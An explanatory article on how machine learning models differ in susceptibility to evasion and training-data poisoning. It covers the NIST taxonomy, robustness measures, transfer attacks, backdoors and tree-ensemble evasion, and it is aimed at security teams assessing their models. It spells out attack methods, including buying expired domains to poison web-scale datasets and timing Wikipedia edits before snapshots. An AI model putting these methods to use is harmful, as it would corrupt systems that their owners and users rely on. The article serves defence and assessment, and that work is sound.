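# How Machine Learning Models Differ in Susceptibility to Evasion and Data Poisoning, and How to Assess and Record It

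## What evasion and poisoning are, and how susceptibility is measured

Developers build a machine learning model by gathering examples and running a training algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit those examples. The model then makes predictions about new inputs. Spam filters, malware detectors and face recognition systems all work this way. An attacker can interfere with such a system in two ways. In *evasion*, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. In *poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants.

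*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the evasion of spam filters to work published in 2004, and the first poisoning attack, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for linear models and neural networks, and the field then grew quickly.

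A model's *susceptibility* is how badly it fails under an attack of stated type and strength. Most of the trouble in comparing models comes from leaving the type and strength unstated.

### Two attacks on one spam filter

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Suppose a spam filter gives each word a weight: "winner" +2, "free" +1, "invoice" −1.5, "meeting" −2. It marks a message as spam when the weights of its words add up to more than zero. A sales pitch containing "free" and "winner" scores 3 and goes to the spam folder. The spammer needs those words to sell anything, so he keeps them and adds "meeting" and "invoice". The total drops to −0.5 and the message reaches the inbox.

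Now suppose the filter's owner retrains it every week on mail that users have sorted. The spammer opens a few hundred accounts, sends them messages full of "winner" and "free", and clicks "not spam" on each one. After the next retraining, the weight of "winner" might fall to −1 and that of "free" to 0. The original pitch, with no words added, would then score −1 and pass. This attack, called poisoning, takes longer than evasion and needs a way into the training data, but afterwards the pitch gets through to every user of the filter until someone repairs the weights.

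Vassilev and colleagues describe several large real-world poisoning attempts around 2016, in which attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison the classifier behind Gmail's spam filter. The attackers could attempt this because the filter's owners continuously updated it on newly received mail.

### The NIST taxonomy

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive systems, which output a class or a number, it lists three attacker goals. An availability breakdown stops people from getting reliable service. An integrity violation makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. This matters for evasion mainly because an attacker who has extracted a model can prepare stronger attacks on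 it. Evasion is an integrity violation, and poisoning can cause either an integrity violation or an availability breakdown.

The capabilities are easier to grasp in terms of the spam filter.

| Capability | For the spam filter | Attacks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Sending or sorting mail on which the owner trains | Data poisoning |
| Testing data control | Choosing the wording of a message | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
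| Query access | Sending test messages and seeing which arrive | Black-box evasion |
| Model control | Changing the weights directly | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | Changing the training program or a library it uses | Some backdoors |
| Label limit | Sending mail that someone else will label | Clean-label poisoning |

The last entry is really a restriction on the attacker. Each attack in the taxonomy also has an identifier that is useful in records, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion. Anyone copying identifiers from the index should check for corrections, because Vassilev and colleagues' publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on page x, which is part of the index.

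Generative systems, which produce text, images or other content, have a separate taxonomy. It keeps poisoning and adds the goal of misuse enablement, in which the attacker bypasses the owner's restrictions on outputs. It also adds the capability of resource control, the power to alter documents or web pages that the system will take in while running. This capability makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which the attacker plants instructions in that material. A model's architecture does not determine which taxonomy applies. A language model fine-tuned to sort mail into spam and legitimate messages is doing prediction, so the measures below apply to it just as they apply to the four-word filter.

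### Kinds of poisoning

Cavallaro and De Cristofaro (2023), in *Security and Privacy of AI*, write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. The defender has a set D of M clean examples, and the attacker adds a set D* of N poisoned ones. Training then produces the parameters

θ* = argmin over θ of L(θ, D ∪ D*)

where L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's outputs depart from the labels. The attacker chooses D* so that θ*, which comes out of the defender's own perfectly ordinary training, does as well as possible by the attacker's objective. The kinds of poisoning differ in that objective.

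*Availability poisoning* is meant to cause errors on inputs in general. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely downloaded spam filter, by sending it emails that each contained all 98,568 words of an English dictionary. The filter trained on them as spam, so it gave ordinary words higher spam scores and began to remove legitimate mail from the inbox. With 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. Standard accuracy figures usually reveal such an attack, though perhaps only after deployment.

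*Targeted poisoning* aims at a few chosen inputs or, in its subpopulation form, at everything from one group, such as all mail from a particular firm. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from being seen, and so sends the victim spam containing the rival's company name, products and staff. Using 300 attack emails, and guessing only 30% of the words in the target message, they changed the filter's classification of 60% of their 20 targets. They count this as an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail. NIST classes targeted poisoning as an integrity attack, so readers comparing older papers with newer ones should go by what the attack does rather than its category.

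A *backdoor* is a result of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears in the input. The spammer might get mail containing an odd phrase into the training data, labelled as legitimate, and later put the phrase into any message he wants delivered. Triggers used in research include a small patch in the corner of an image and, against face recognition, sunglasses and earrings. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and testing data. They also leave accuracy on ordinary test data largely unchanged, so the check that catches availability poisoning does not detect them.

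Any of these can be *clean-label*, meaning that the attacker controls only the examples and the labels stay correct. The dictionary emails, for example, were spam, and a careful person would have labeled them as spam. Malware classifiers are exposed to the same kind of attack when developers train them on files from a shared threat-intelligence platform, where anyone can submit files and antivirus products supply the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than other backdoors, but an audit of the labels will not reveal them.

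Some papers use the term "data poisoning" loosely. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, trained filters on one collection of messages, tested them on another, and described this as simulating data poisoning. No attacker altered the training data, so the experiment measures how well a filter works on unfamiliar messages. That is useful to know, but it isn't evidence about poisoning.

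### White-box and black-box access

A *white-box* attack assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its architecture, its parameters and usually its training data. In *Adversarial Learning*, an early work on attacking linear classifiers, Lowd and Meek objected that it is unrealistic to assume a spammer has perfect knowledge of a filter. They are surely right about spammers, but NIST keeps the assumption because it tests a model against the worst case, and a defence that survives the worst case does not depend on the attacker's ignorance.

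A *black-box* attack uses at most the model's outputs. In score-based attacks, the attacker sees the model's confidence in each class and can estimate from it which small changes help. In decision-based attacks, the attacker sees only the final label and has to search along the boundary between classes. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who can't query the model can still prepare the attack on a substitute, called a *surrogate model*, and rely on transferability, the tendency of an attack prepared on one model to work on another. Tang and Li did this by choosing words with a support vector machine, then adding them to spam aimed at filters built on the much more complex language models GPT-2 and BERT. Grey-box attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

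These labels are imprecise. NIST lists the SpamBayes attack as white-box, but the basic dictionary version only requires the attacker to guess what language the victim's email is written in.

### How large a change

Tests limit how much an attacker may change an input. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a spam message with a genuine one, and every model would count as failing. This limit is called the *perturbation budget*, written ε, and is measured by a stated distance. If x is the input and δ is the list of changes to its n features (pixels, word counts, file properties), the attacker may use any δ whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. The four usual distances allow quite different kinds of change.

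| Distance | How to compute it | What a budget lets the attacker do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Count the features that changed | Change a few features, each as much as he likes |
| L1 | Add up the absolute changes | Spend a fixed total, on one feature or on many |
| L2 | √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | Make many slight changes cheaply, a big one only at high cost |
| L∞ | Take the largest absolute change | Change every feature at once, none by more than ε |

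In an image whose pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 by all four measures. Brightening 100 pixels by 0.1 each gives an L0 distance of 100, an L1 distance of 10, an L2 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 0.1. Which change is larger therefore depends on the measure, so "ε = 1" can't be interpreted unless the measure is also given.

These distances come from work on images, where a small δ almost guarantees that a person sees the same picture. Cavallaro and De Cristofaro point out that for software, network traffic or text, the size of the change may matter little, because altered malware still has to run and an altered spam email still has to sell something. Lowd and Meek gave each feature its own weight per unit of change. Adding up the weighted changes gives a weighted L1 distance, which is closer to how a spammer would think about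 wording. Real attackers may not think in distances. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 as adversarial, and their creators had cropped, masked or blurred images. Cropping takes an attacker a few seconds and can produce a very large L2 distance.

### The measures

The *minimum perturbation* of an input is the smallest change that alters the model's decision. With C for the classifier,

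r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that C(x + δ) ≠ C(x)

where x + δ must still be a valid input. For the sales pitch in the four-word filter, measured by L0 with each word as one feature, r = 2. No single addition or deletion brings the score from 3 to zero or below, and two additions do.

*Robust accuracy* describes a whole test set. It is the share of inputs still classified correctly when each is attacked within the budget. For n inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and attacked versions xᵢ + δᵢ,

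RA(ε) = (number of i for which C(xᵢ + δᵢ) = yᵢ) / n, with every ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

An input survives a perfect attack exactly when the model classifies it correctly to begin with and its minimum perturbation exceeds ε. Real attacks can miss changes that would have worked, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure. Some miss them systematically, as with gradient masking, where the model's gradients are useless to the attack and the model looks more robust than it is. The usual remedy is an adaptive attack, designed for the particular model and defence under test. A *certificate* proves that no attack within a stated budget can change a given prediction, so the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified is a lower bound on robust accuracy at that budget.

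The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal:

ASR = successful attempts / all attempts

An attack success rate needs a definition of both a success and an attempt. Say a model classifies 95 of 100 inputs correctly and an attack flips 38 of those. Robust accuracy is 57%. The success rate is 40% if the five inputs that were already wrong are excluded, and 38% if they count as failed attempts. It falls further if only errors into a particular wrong class count as successes. For a backdoor, the attempts are inputs carrying the trigger. The tester also needs the model's accuracy on clean inputs, because a model that gave the attacker's answer to every input would have a 100% success rate.

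The *poisoning budget* is how much training data the attacker controls, given as a count N and as a share N/(M + N), where M is the number of clean examples. Either figure alone can mislead. Nelson and colleagues give 300 attack emails in one experiment as 16% of the original training emails, although 300 is 6% of the 5,000-message inbox they describe. Readers can notice the mismatch only because the paper also gives the count. The share also depends on the unit being counted. In their dictionary attack, 204 attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about seven times as many tokens (words and similar fragments) as the original mail.

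The claim "model A is more vulnerable than model B" is useful to others only if it is stated with at least the attack, the budget with its distance or unit, and the dataset. Suppose A keeps 80% robust accuracy when the spammer may add one word and 20% when he may add five, while B keeps 65% and 45%. A is more robust than B at the first budget but less robust at the second. Changing the attack or the dataset can also reverse the ranking. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers do not share assumptions and methods.

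### Susceptibility, exposure and consequence

Even a complete comparison covers only how the models behave once an attack reaches them. *Exposure* is whether, and how easily, an attacker can reach a model's inputs, outputs, weights or training data. *Consequence* is the harm a wrong output causes. NIST defines risk as a combination of how much something threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. Susceptibility and exposure both belong to the first part. NIST declines to recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, because it considers this too dependent on the use.

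A model can rate high on one of the three and low on another. One that sorts scanned invoices inside an office may fail under the mildest attack and still deserve little attention, if nobody outside can submit an invoice or see a result and a clerk checks the totals. A face recognition service open to the public may do far better in tests but deserve far more attention. ID.me, which verified identities for several US state workforce agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, including some that used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driver's licences past the service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

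## Finding which attacks can reach each model

A security team responsible for thirty models can't try every attack on all of them, and outsiders couldn't carry out many of those attacks anyway. The team should first list its models and work out what an outsider could do to each one.

### The inventory

The list should cover models the organisation bought and models embedded in other products, as well as those it built. An antivirus program may contain a malware classifier, and a payment service may contain a fraud model. The people who run these products may not think of them as machine learning, but a stranger can attack them by sending a file or making a payment. Third-party models are common. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, and only 24.3% said they used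 no third-party models.

The team then answers the same questions for every model.

| Question | What to find out | Attacks it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the inputs? | Who writes the content, as well as who uploads it | Evasion; setting off a backdoor |
| What does the model return? | Score, label or text, who sees it, and how many queries they may make | Black-box evasion; copying the model |
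| Are its weights or its base model public? | Exact name and version of both | White-box evasion; attacks through a surrogate |
| Where does the training data come from? | Own records, customers, suppliers, the web | Poisoning |
| How often does someone retrain it? | The schedule, and who checks the new data | Repeated poisoning |
| Can users influence the labels? | "Not spam" buttons, ratings, corrections | Poisoning with false labels |

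Assessors can easily misjudge who controls a model's inputs, because the person who uploads a document often isn't the person who wrote it. At an insurer, the program that sorts claims letters might be accessible only to clerks, but claimants write the letters. Outputs can also reach people who have no account on the system. A customer whose card payment fails has probably learned that the fraud model flagged it.

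When nobody knows an answer, the team should write "unknown" rather than "no". For example, if a supplier refuses to say where its training data came from, poisoning stays on that model's list of possible attacks.

### Why secrecy gives limited protection

Keeping the weights secret prevents a white-box attack, but the attacker can still prepare an attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out when this succeeds. They began by writing evasion and poisoning as one problem:

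x* = argmax over x′ in Φ(x) of A(x′, y, κ)

Here x is the original example, y is its label, Φ(x) is the set of altered versions the attacker can make, κ is what the attacker knows, and A measures how well the attack works. In evasion, x′ is an input to the trained model and A is the model's loss on it. In poisoning, x′ is a training example and A is the model's loss on clean data after training on x′.

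Evasion and poisoning attacks use the same basic procedure. The attacker computes the gradient of A, the direction in which small changes to x′ increase A fastest. He changes x′ slightly in that direction, moves it back into Φ(x) if it falls outside, and repeats until A stops increasing. The gradient is harder to compute for poisoning because it has to account for how the model's weights would change in response to the altered training example. An attacker who doesn't have the target model runs the procedure on his surrogate.

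For evasion with a small L2 budget ε, the effect on the target has a simple form. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and ĝ the same gradient for the surrogate. The attacker spends his budget in the direction of ĝ, and the target's loss rises by approximately

ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, limits how much damage an attack can do, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine measures *gradient alignment*. It is 1 when the surrogate's and target's gradients point the same way, as they do in a white-box attack, and 0 when they are at right angles, so it is the fraction of the white-box effect that the attacker keeps without access to the target.

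The four-word spam filter has weights of 2, 1, −1.5 and −2 for "winner", "free", "invoice" and "meeting". A spammer who trains his own filter on his own mail might get 1, 2, −1 and −1. His filter wrongly treats "free" as the strongest sign of spam instead of "winner", but the cosine between the two sets of weights is still 0.85. If he could change word counts by fractions, changes based on his own weights would have 85% of the effect of changes based on the real ones.

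Surrogates also differ in how much their loss varies when trained on a different sample of the same kind of data. An attack on a highly variable surrogate may exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. Variability and gradient size both depend on complexity, which a developer can reduce through *regularisation*, usually a penalty during training that keeps the weights small. Strong regularisation tends to make a target harder to attack and a surrogate more useful for evasion. Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient sizes are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their tests, the logistic classifier with weak regularisation had the largest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

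The evasion tests used images of handwritten eights and nines, with 5,900 to train the targets and a different 5,900 to train the surrogates. At ε = 1, which allows a change of about 0.036 to each of the 784 pixels, a white-box attack raised the error of a weakly regularised linear support vector machine (SVM) from 3% to 96%. The error of a strongly regularised SVM rose only from 2% to 19%.

The results also show how much keeping the model secret protected it. The table gives the error of the weakly regularised logistic classifier under a white-box attack and under an attack prepared on the strongly regularised SVM without querying the target.

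| L2 budget | White-box attack | Attack through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 26% |
| 2 | 100% | 82% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

Secrecy helped a great deal at the smallest budget but made no difference at the largest. Hiding the training data added little protection. At ε = 2, attacks prepared on the same SVM caused an average error of 64% across twelve targets when the surrogate had a fifth of the images, compared with 69% when it had all of them.

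For malware, Demontis and colleagues used the Drebin collection of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. The attacker could only add features, such as permissions, to avoid breaking the malware. In a white-box attack, adding five features got 98% of malicious apps past the weakly regularised linear SVM and 27% past the strongly regularised one. About an eighth got past either model without any added features. With thirty added features, attacks prepared on the strongly regularised surrogate SVM got an average of 62% of malicious apps past the target models, compared with 43% for attacks prepared on the weakly regularised one.

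Transferred attacks at ε = 1 made random forests, which are sets of decision trees that vote, misclassify 42% to 54% of the digits, but attacks that added thirty features got at most 15% of the malware past them. The L2 attack on digits changes almost every pixel slightly, and some trees switched their answer when a pixel rose above a threshold as low as 0.002. The L1 attack on malware changes only a few features, so most trees never test a changed feature. A team that knew only the digit results would have greatly overestimated how susceptible a malware-detecting forest is.

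Poisoning transferred much less well. Demontis and colleagues trained digit classifiers on 500 images and added up to 125 poisoned ones (20% of the total). With 5% poisoned, a white-box attack raised the error of the weakly regularised linear SVM to 30% and that of the strongly regularised one to 6%. Even with 20% poisoned, transferred attacks raised average error across thirteen targets from about 4% to only 6% to 17%. Forests were hardly affected. One transferred attack caused more error than the white-box attack on the same SVM (40% against 34%), probably because a smoother surrogate helped the search avoid poor local optima. The best surrogates for poisoning generally had about the same regularisation as the target, so an outside attacker would have to guess the target's regularisation. On a smaller set of face images, the choice between strongly and weakly regularised surrogates made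 no significant difference.

Gradient alignment predicted how well attacks transferred far better for evasion than for poisoning. Its correlation with the ratio of black-box to white-box error was 0.91 for evasion on digits, 0.69 for evasion on malware and 0.31 for poisoning on digits. All the models were small binary classifiers, and the attacker knew which features they used and had data from the same source. An outsider attacking a commercial malware detector may have neither advantage, but might be able to query the detector, which Demontis and colleagues did not allow.

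### Models with a common parent

Many developers take a published model (a base checkpoint) and fine-tune it, training it further on their own data. In the survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models. *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that fine-tuned models are particularly vulnerable to transferred attacks if the base checkpoint is publicly known. The attacker can build a surrogate from the same checkpoint, and it will share many of the target's properties.

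This fits the formula above, since two models that started from the same weights probably have well-aligned gradients. An organisation's own models may therefore be vulnerable to the same attacks. If a company fine-tunes one checkpoint into a spam filter, a phishing detector and a filter for abusive messages, a trick that works on one may work on all three, and also on a backup classifier from the same checkpoint. I would treat this as a likely but unmeasured risk, because NCSC gives no figures and Demontis and colleagues did not test models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

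Poisoning can also reach a model through a shared parent. Grosse and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a backdoor in a model that others will fine-tune doesn't need to touch their training data. The inventory should therefore give the exact checkpoint each model was fine-tuned from, so that the team can find every model descended from it.

### Reaching the training data

Research on poisoning usually assumes that the attacker can alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would do it. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright keep the maintainers from distributing the images. Each user has to download the images from those addresses. By then some of the domains have expired, and anyone who buys one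 can serve new images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues call this *split-view poisoning*.

At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough lapsed domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets, for $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year and some domains had already lapsed.

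To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten of them and logged the requests. They served no images, but counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated an attack on their own copy of LAION-400M. Because an attacker could not edit captions, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the dataset) whose captions already suited the attack. An image-text model trained on the result misclassified the targeted image as the attacker wanted in 60% of cases.

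Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia, using a method that Carlini and colleagues call *frontrunning*. Developers train on snapshots of Wikipedia, and the snapshot program goes through the articles in a predictable order. The researchers could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about 30 minutes. An attacker could edit the article just before then, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a moderator removed it soon afterwards. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of English articles could be poisoned this way, and a median of 8.2% in other languages, though bans and limits on editing would probably stop anyone from poisoning that many.

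Some of this has changed since Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers. Six of the datasets now come with cryptographic hashes, fingerprints that reveal any change to a file, and the most popular download tool has an option to check them. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals exactly. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed saving articles in random order or holding back the snapshot until moderators had reviewed recent edits.

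A team that trains on web data should record which datasets it downloads by URL and whether its download tool checks hashes. It should ask the supplier of any base model for the same information.

### What outsiders can reach, and what attackers do

Grosse and colleagues surveyed practitioners between April and July 2023 about what third parties could reach: the training data, the model's inputs, its weights and its outputs. These were the most common answers.

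| What a third party can reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 25.1% |
| Inputs only | 7.4% |
| Everything except the weights | 2.6% |
| Everything except the training data | 1.8% |
| Everything | 1.8% |
| At least one question unanswered | 25.1% |

White-box evasion was possible for only 4.1% of respondents' models, and black-box evasion for 34.6%. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they do in practice. For example, most of the black-box attacks they looked at needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. This comparison overstates the mismatch, because an attack that needs 100 queries also works on a model with no limit, and about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

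Among respondents, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data. Yet at least 42% of that group took some of the data from public sources, where an outsider might have altered it before they collected it. Most poisoning papers assume that the attacker alters 10% to 30% of the training set. If a team takes 20% of its data from the web, an attacker could alter less than 20%, because no single attacker controls all those pages. The shares that Carlini and colleagues could have bought, well under 1%, are a better guide to how much an outsider might alter.

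The respondents were volunteers, mostly from Europe and North America, and the survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Its percentages are useful for comparison but can't replace an organisation's own answers.

There is less evidence about real attackers. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues brought together researchers from industry and academia. They could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to evade a model, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion and argues that the most practical attacks there are blind changes, made without knowing the model or querying it. Carlini and colleagues looked for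 signs that someone had already used split-view poisoning on two datasets and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements.

This is weak evidence that sophisticated attacks don't happen, since a victim who finds an altered file usually can't tell how the attacker chose the changes. It is better evidence that attackers often don't need such attacks. A model can still be vulnerable to attackers who don't use gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes and keeps whichever works best. This is the same search that a gradient attack performs, but with less information to guide it.

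Crude attacks belong on the list for every model whose inputs an outsider controls. Gradient attacks are a priority where the parent model or the weights are public, or where a wrong output would do serious harm.

### Planning for the model's failure

NCSC advises teams to start by learning how known attacks exploit the inherent weaknesses of machine learning, and at what stage of a model's life each attack occurs. It recommends MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and case studies. The team should then treat the model as one component of a larger system and document the model's inputs, outputs and limitations. It should also work through the worst case, including what would happen if the error rate suddenly rose or the model stopped working, and how anyone would notice. NCSC points out that the team can't rely on the model itself to reveal its errors.

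Strangers write the spam filter's inputs, users supply its labels, and a spammer can open an account to see which messages reach the inbox. The filter is therefore exposed to black-box evasion, poisoning with false labels, and backdoors. In the worst case, it starts hiding legitimate mail, and users don't complain because they don't know what they are missing. The owner could track how many messages users move out of the spam folder, but an attacker can click "not spam" too, so someone should also read a random sample of what the filter removed.

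## Evasion of linear, kernel, nearest-neighbour and tree models

Anyone who knows a linear model's weights can calculate the minimum perturbation exactly, but for most other models a tester has to search for it. A weak search finds perturbations larger than necessary, which makes the model look more robust than it is. Comparisons between model families therefore depend partly on how good the attack on each one was.

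### Linear models

A binary linear model adds up its weighted features and a constant, f(x) = w·x + b, and picks the class from the sign of the result. When the attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. By Hölder's inequality, a standard result in mathematics, that change can't exceed ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where p is the attacker's distance and q is its *dual*, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1. Some choice of δ always reaches the limit. The smallest change that brings the score to zero therefore has size

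r(x) = |f(x)| / ‖w‖_q

and anything slightly larger changes the decision. L2 is its own dual, while L1 and L∞ are each other's. Under L∞ the attacker moves every feature, so the sum of all the absolute weights matters. Under L1 he does best to spend his whole budget on the feature with the largest weight, so only that weight matters.

Two models each give the same input a score of 1.5. The sparse model has a single weight of 3, and the dense model has nine weights of 1.

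| Attacker's distance | Sparse model | Dense model | Easier to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | 1.5 / 1 = 1.5 | Sparse |
| L2 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | Neither |
| L∞ | 1.5 / 3 = 0.5 | 1.5 / 9 ≈ 0.17 | Dense |

The ranking depends on which changes are difficult for the attacker. The sparse model is the worse choice against a spammer who needs to add as few words as possible, and the dense one is worse against someone who can add faint noise to a whole scanned page. The formula doesn't cover L0, but if no feature can move by more than 1, the attacker needs to change one feature in the sparse model and two in the dense one.

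Restrictions on real inputs, such as pixels that can't go below black, can only make the attacker's task harder, so r(x) still works as a certificate. In the four-word spam filter, the sales pitch scores 3 and the largest weight is 2, so by the formula an L1 attacker needs 1.5 copies of "meeting". He can't add half a word, so he needs two.

Small weights alone don't protect a model. Multiplying every weight and the constant by ten changes neither the model's decisions nor the distances from inputs to the decision boundary, because the score is also multiplied by ten. Regularisation helps when it shrinks the weights more than the scores, or when it spreads the weights in a way that makes evasion harder under the distance measure used for the attacker's changes.

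### Tree ensembles

For a smooth non-linear model, the gradient of the score can be used in place of w over short distances. Tree models have no useful gradient. A decision tree tests one feature at a time against a threshold, branching left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds a label or a number. An ensemble combines many trees. In a random forest, the trees are trained separately and vote. In boosted trees, each new tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model sums their outputs.

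Suppose three trees classify a handwritten digit as "2" or "6" by majority vote, each testing a different pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The first two vote "6" if their pixel is above 0.10, and the third votes "6" if its pixel is above 0.40. An image with values of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.50 gets two votes for "2" and one for "6". Raising the first pixel by just over 0.02 gives "6" the majority. The same change would move a linear model's score by about 0.02 times one weight, but it reverses the first tree's vote because that vote depends only on which side of the threshold the pixel is on.

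The same thresholds stop gradient attacks. Changing any of the three pixels by 0.001 changes no vote, so the gradient is zero and the attacker has no direction to follow. A tester who relied on a standard gradient attack would record these trees as robust, although a change of 0.02 makes them misclassify the image.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found minimum perturbations for tree ensembles without gradients. If the ensemble tests a pixel against K thresholds, the pixel has K + 1 intervals, and every value within an interval gives the same prediction. The smallest move into another interval therefore stops at its nearest edge, which leaves a finite number of combinations. They wrote the choice among these as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes/no variable for each test and another variable for each leaf. The constraints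 keep the tests consistent (a pixel below 0.1 is also below 0.4), select one leaf in every tree, and require the total score to change sign. A solver then finds the smallest change and proves that nothing smaller works. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, but the solver solved it for ordinary ensembles.

One study trained seven models to tell twos from sixes using 11,876 images, then attacked 100 test images that every model classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest misclassified at most 0.25% of the full test set, compared with 1.5% for the two linear models. Yet the tree ensembles were the least robust on all four distances, L0, L1, L2 and L∞. An SVM with a Gaussian kernel (RBF-SVM) appeared to be the hardest to evade.

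That ranking is more certain for some models than for others. The solver found the exact minimum change needed to evade the trees, the linear models and a model made of sixty linear classifiers. It could not handle the neural network or the RBF-SVM, so Kantchelian and colleagues attacked those two with gradient descent and, for L0, with a search that changed one pixel at a time. These approximate attacks could have made both models look harder to evade than they were. On these images, the trees were clearly easier to evade than the linear models, and they may also have been easier to evade than the network and the RBF-SVM.

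The sparse linear model was considerably more brittle than the dense one. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to large weights on a few pixels, which fits the L1 row of the table for linear models. Under L∞, concentrated weights would not in themselves make a model easier to evade, so any weakness there would have to come from larger weights overall or lower scores.

It is less clear how far the tree result applies to security data. Many malware detectors record only whether a file has a given property. For such yes/no features, as Kantchelian and colleagues note, L1 and L2 reduce to L0, and the L∞ distance of any change is 1. The attacker must add or remove the property altogether and can't nudge a feature just past a threshold, which is the easiest trick against the digit models. This may be partly why Demontis and colleagues got at most 15% of Android malware past random forests.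 But they crafted their attacks on surrogate models, and a search designed for trees might do better. The trees in the digit test also came last under L0, where nudging gives no advantage, so a team shouldn't assume that yes/no features make a forest safe.

### Hardening against one kind of change

Kantchelian and colleagues also tried to make boosted trees harder to evade. Before adding each tree, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image, choosing the changes that most damaged the current model's prediction. They added the altered images to the training set with their correct labels, then trained the next tree. Over 1,000 rounds, the model learned from more than 11 million altered images. Its test error was 0.20%, slightly lower than the 0.25% of ordinary boosted trees, although it needed deeper trees to achieve this.

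Under L0, the distance used in training, the hardened model was harder to evade than even the RBF-SVM. Under L1, L2 and L∞, it was easier to evade than the ordinary boosted trees. After a day the solver still hadn't found the exact minimum changes needed to evade the hardened model, so the reported figures are the smallest changes found in an hour. The true minimums may be lower but not higher, so the improvement under L0 could be smaller than reported and the losses under the other distances could be larger.

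Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, developed a retraining method that works with any learning algorithm. The defender trains a model, runs an attack on every malicious training example, adds the altered versions to the training set, and trains again. The defender repeats this until the attack produces no new examples, which usually took 5 to 20 rounds. At that point, the model's loss on the enlarged training set is an upper bound on its loss on the original training set under the same attack.

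The guarantee depends on the attack used in retraining. It does not cover a real attacker who finds better changes than that attack did, or who finds different changes easy or hard to make. This helps explain the results for the hardened trees, which were trained on images with a few large changes but never on images with many slight ones.

Li and colleagues tested retraining on the Enron email collection, using 30 yes/no features. It did nearly as well as an earlier method that optimises directly against the attacker but can't handle more than 10 to 30 features. An SVM without retraining was much easier to evade. A spam filter's owner could use retraining without changing the learning algorithm, as long as the simulated spammer's costs resemble those of real spammers.

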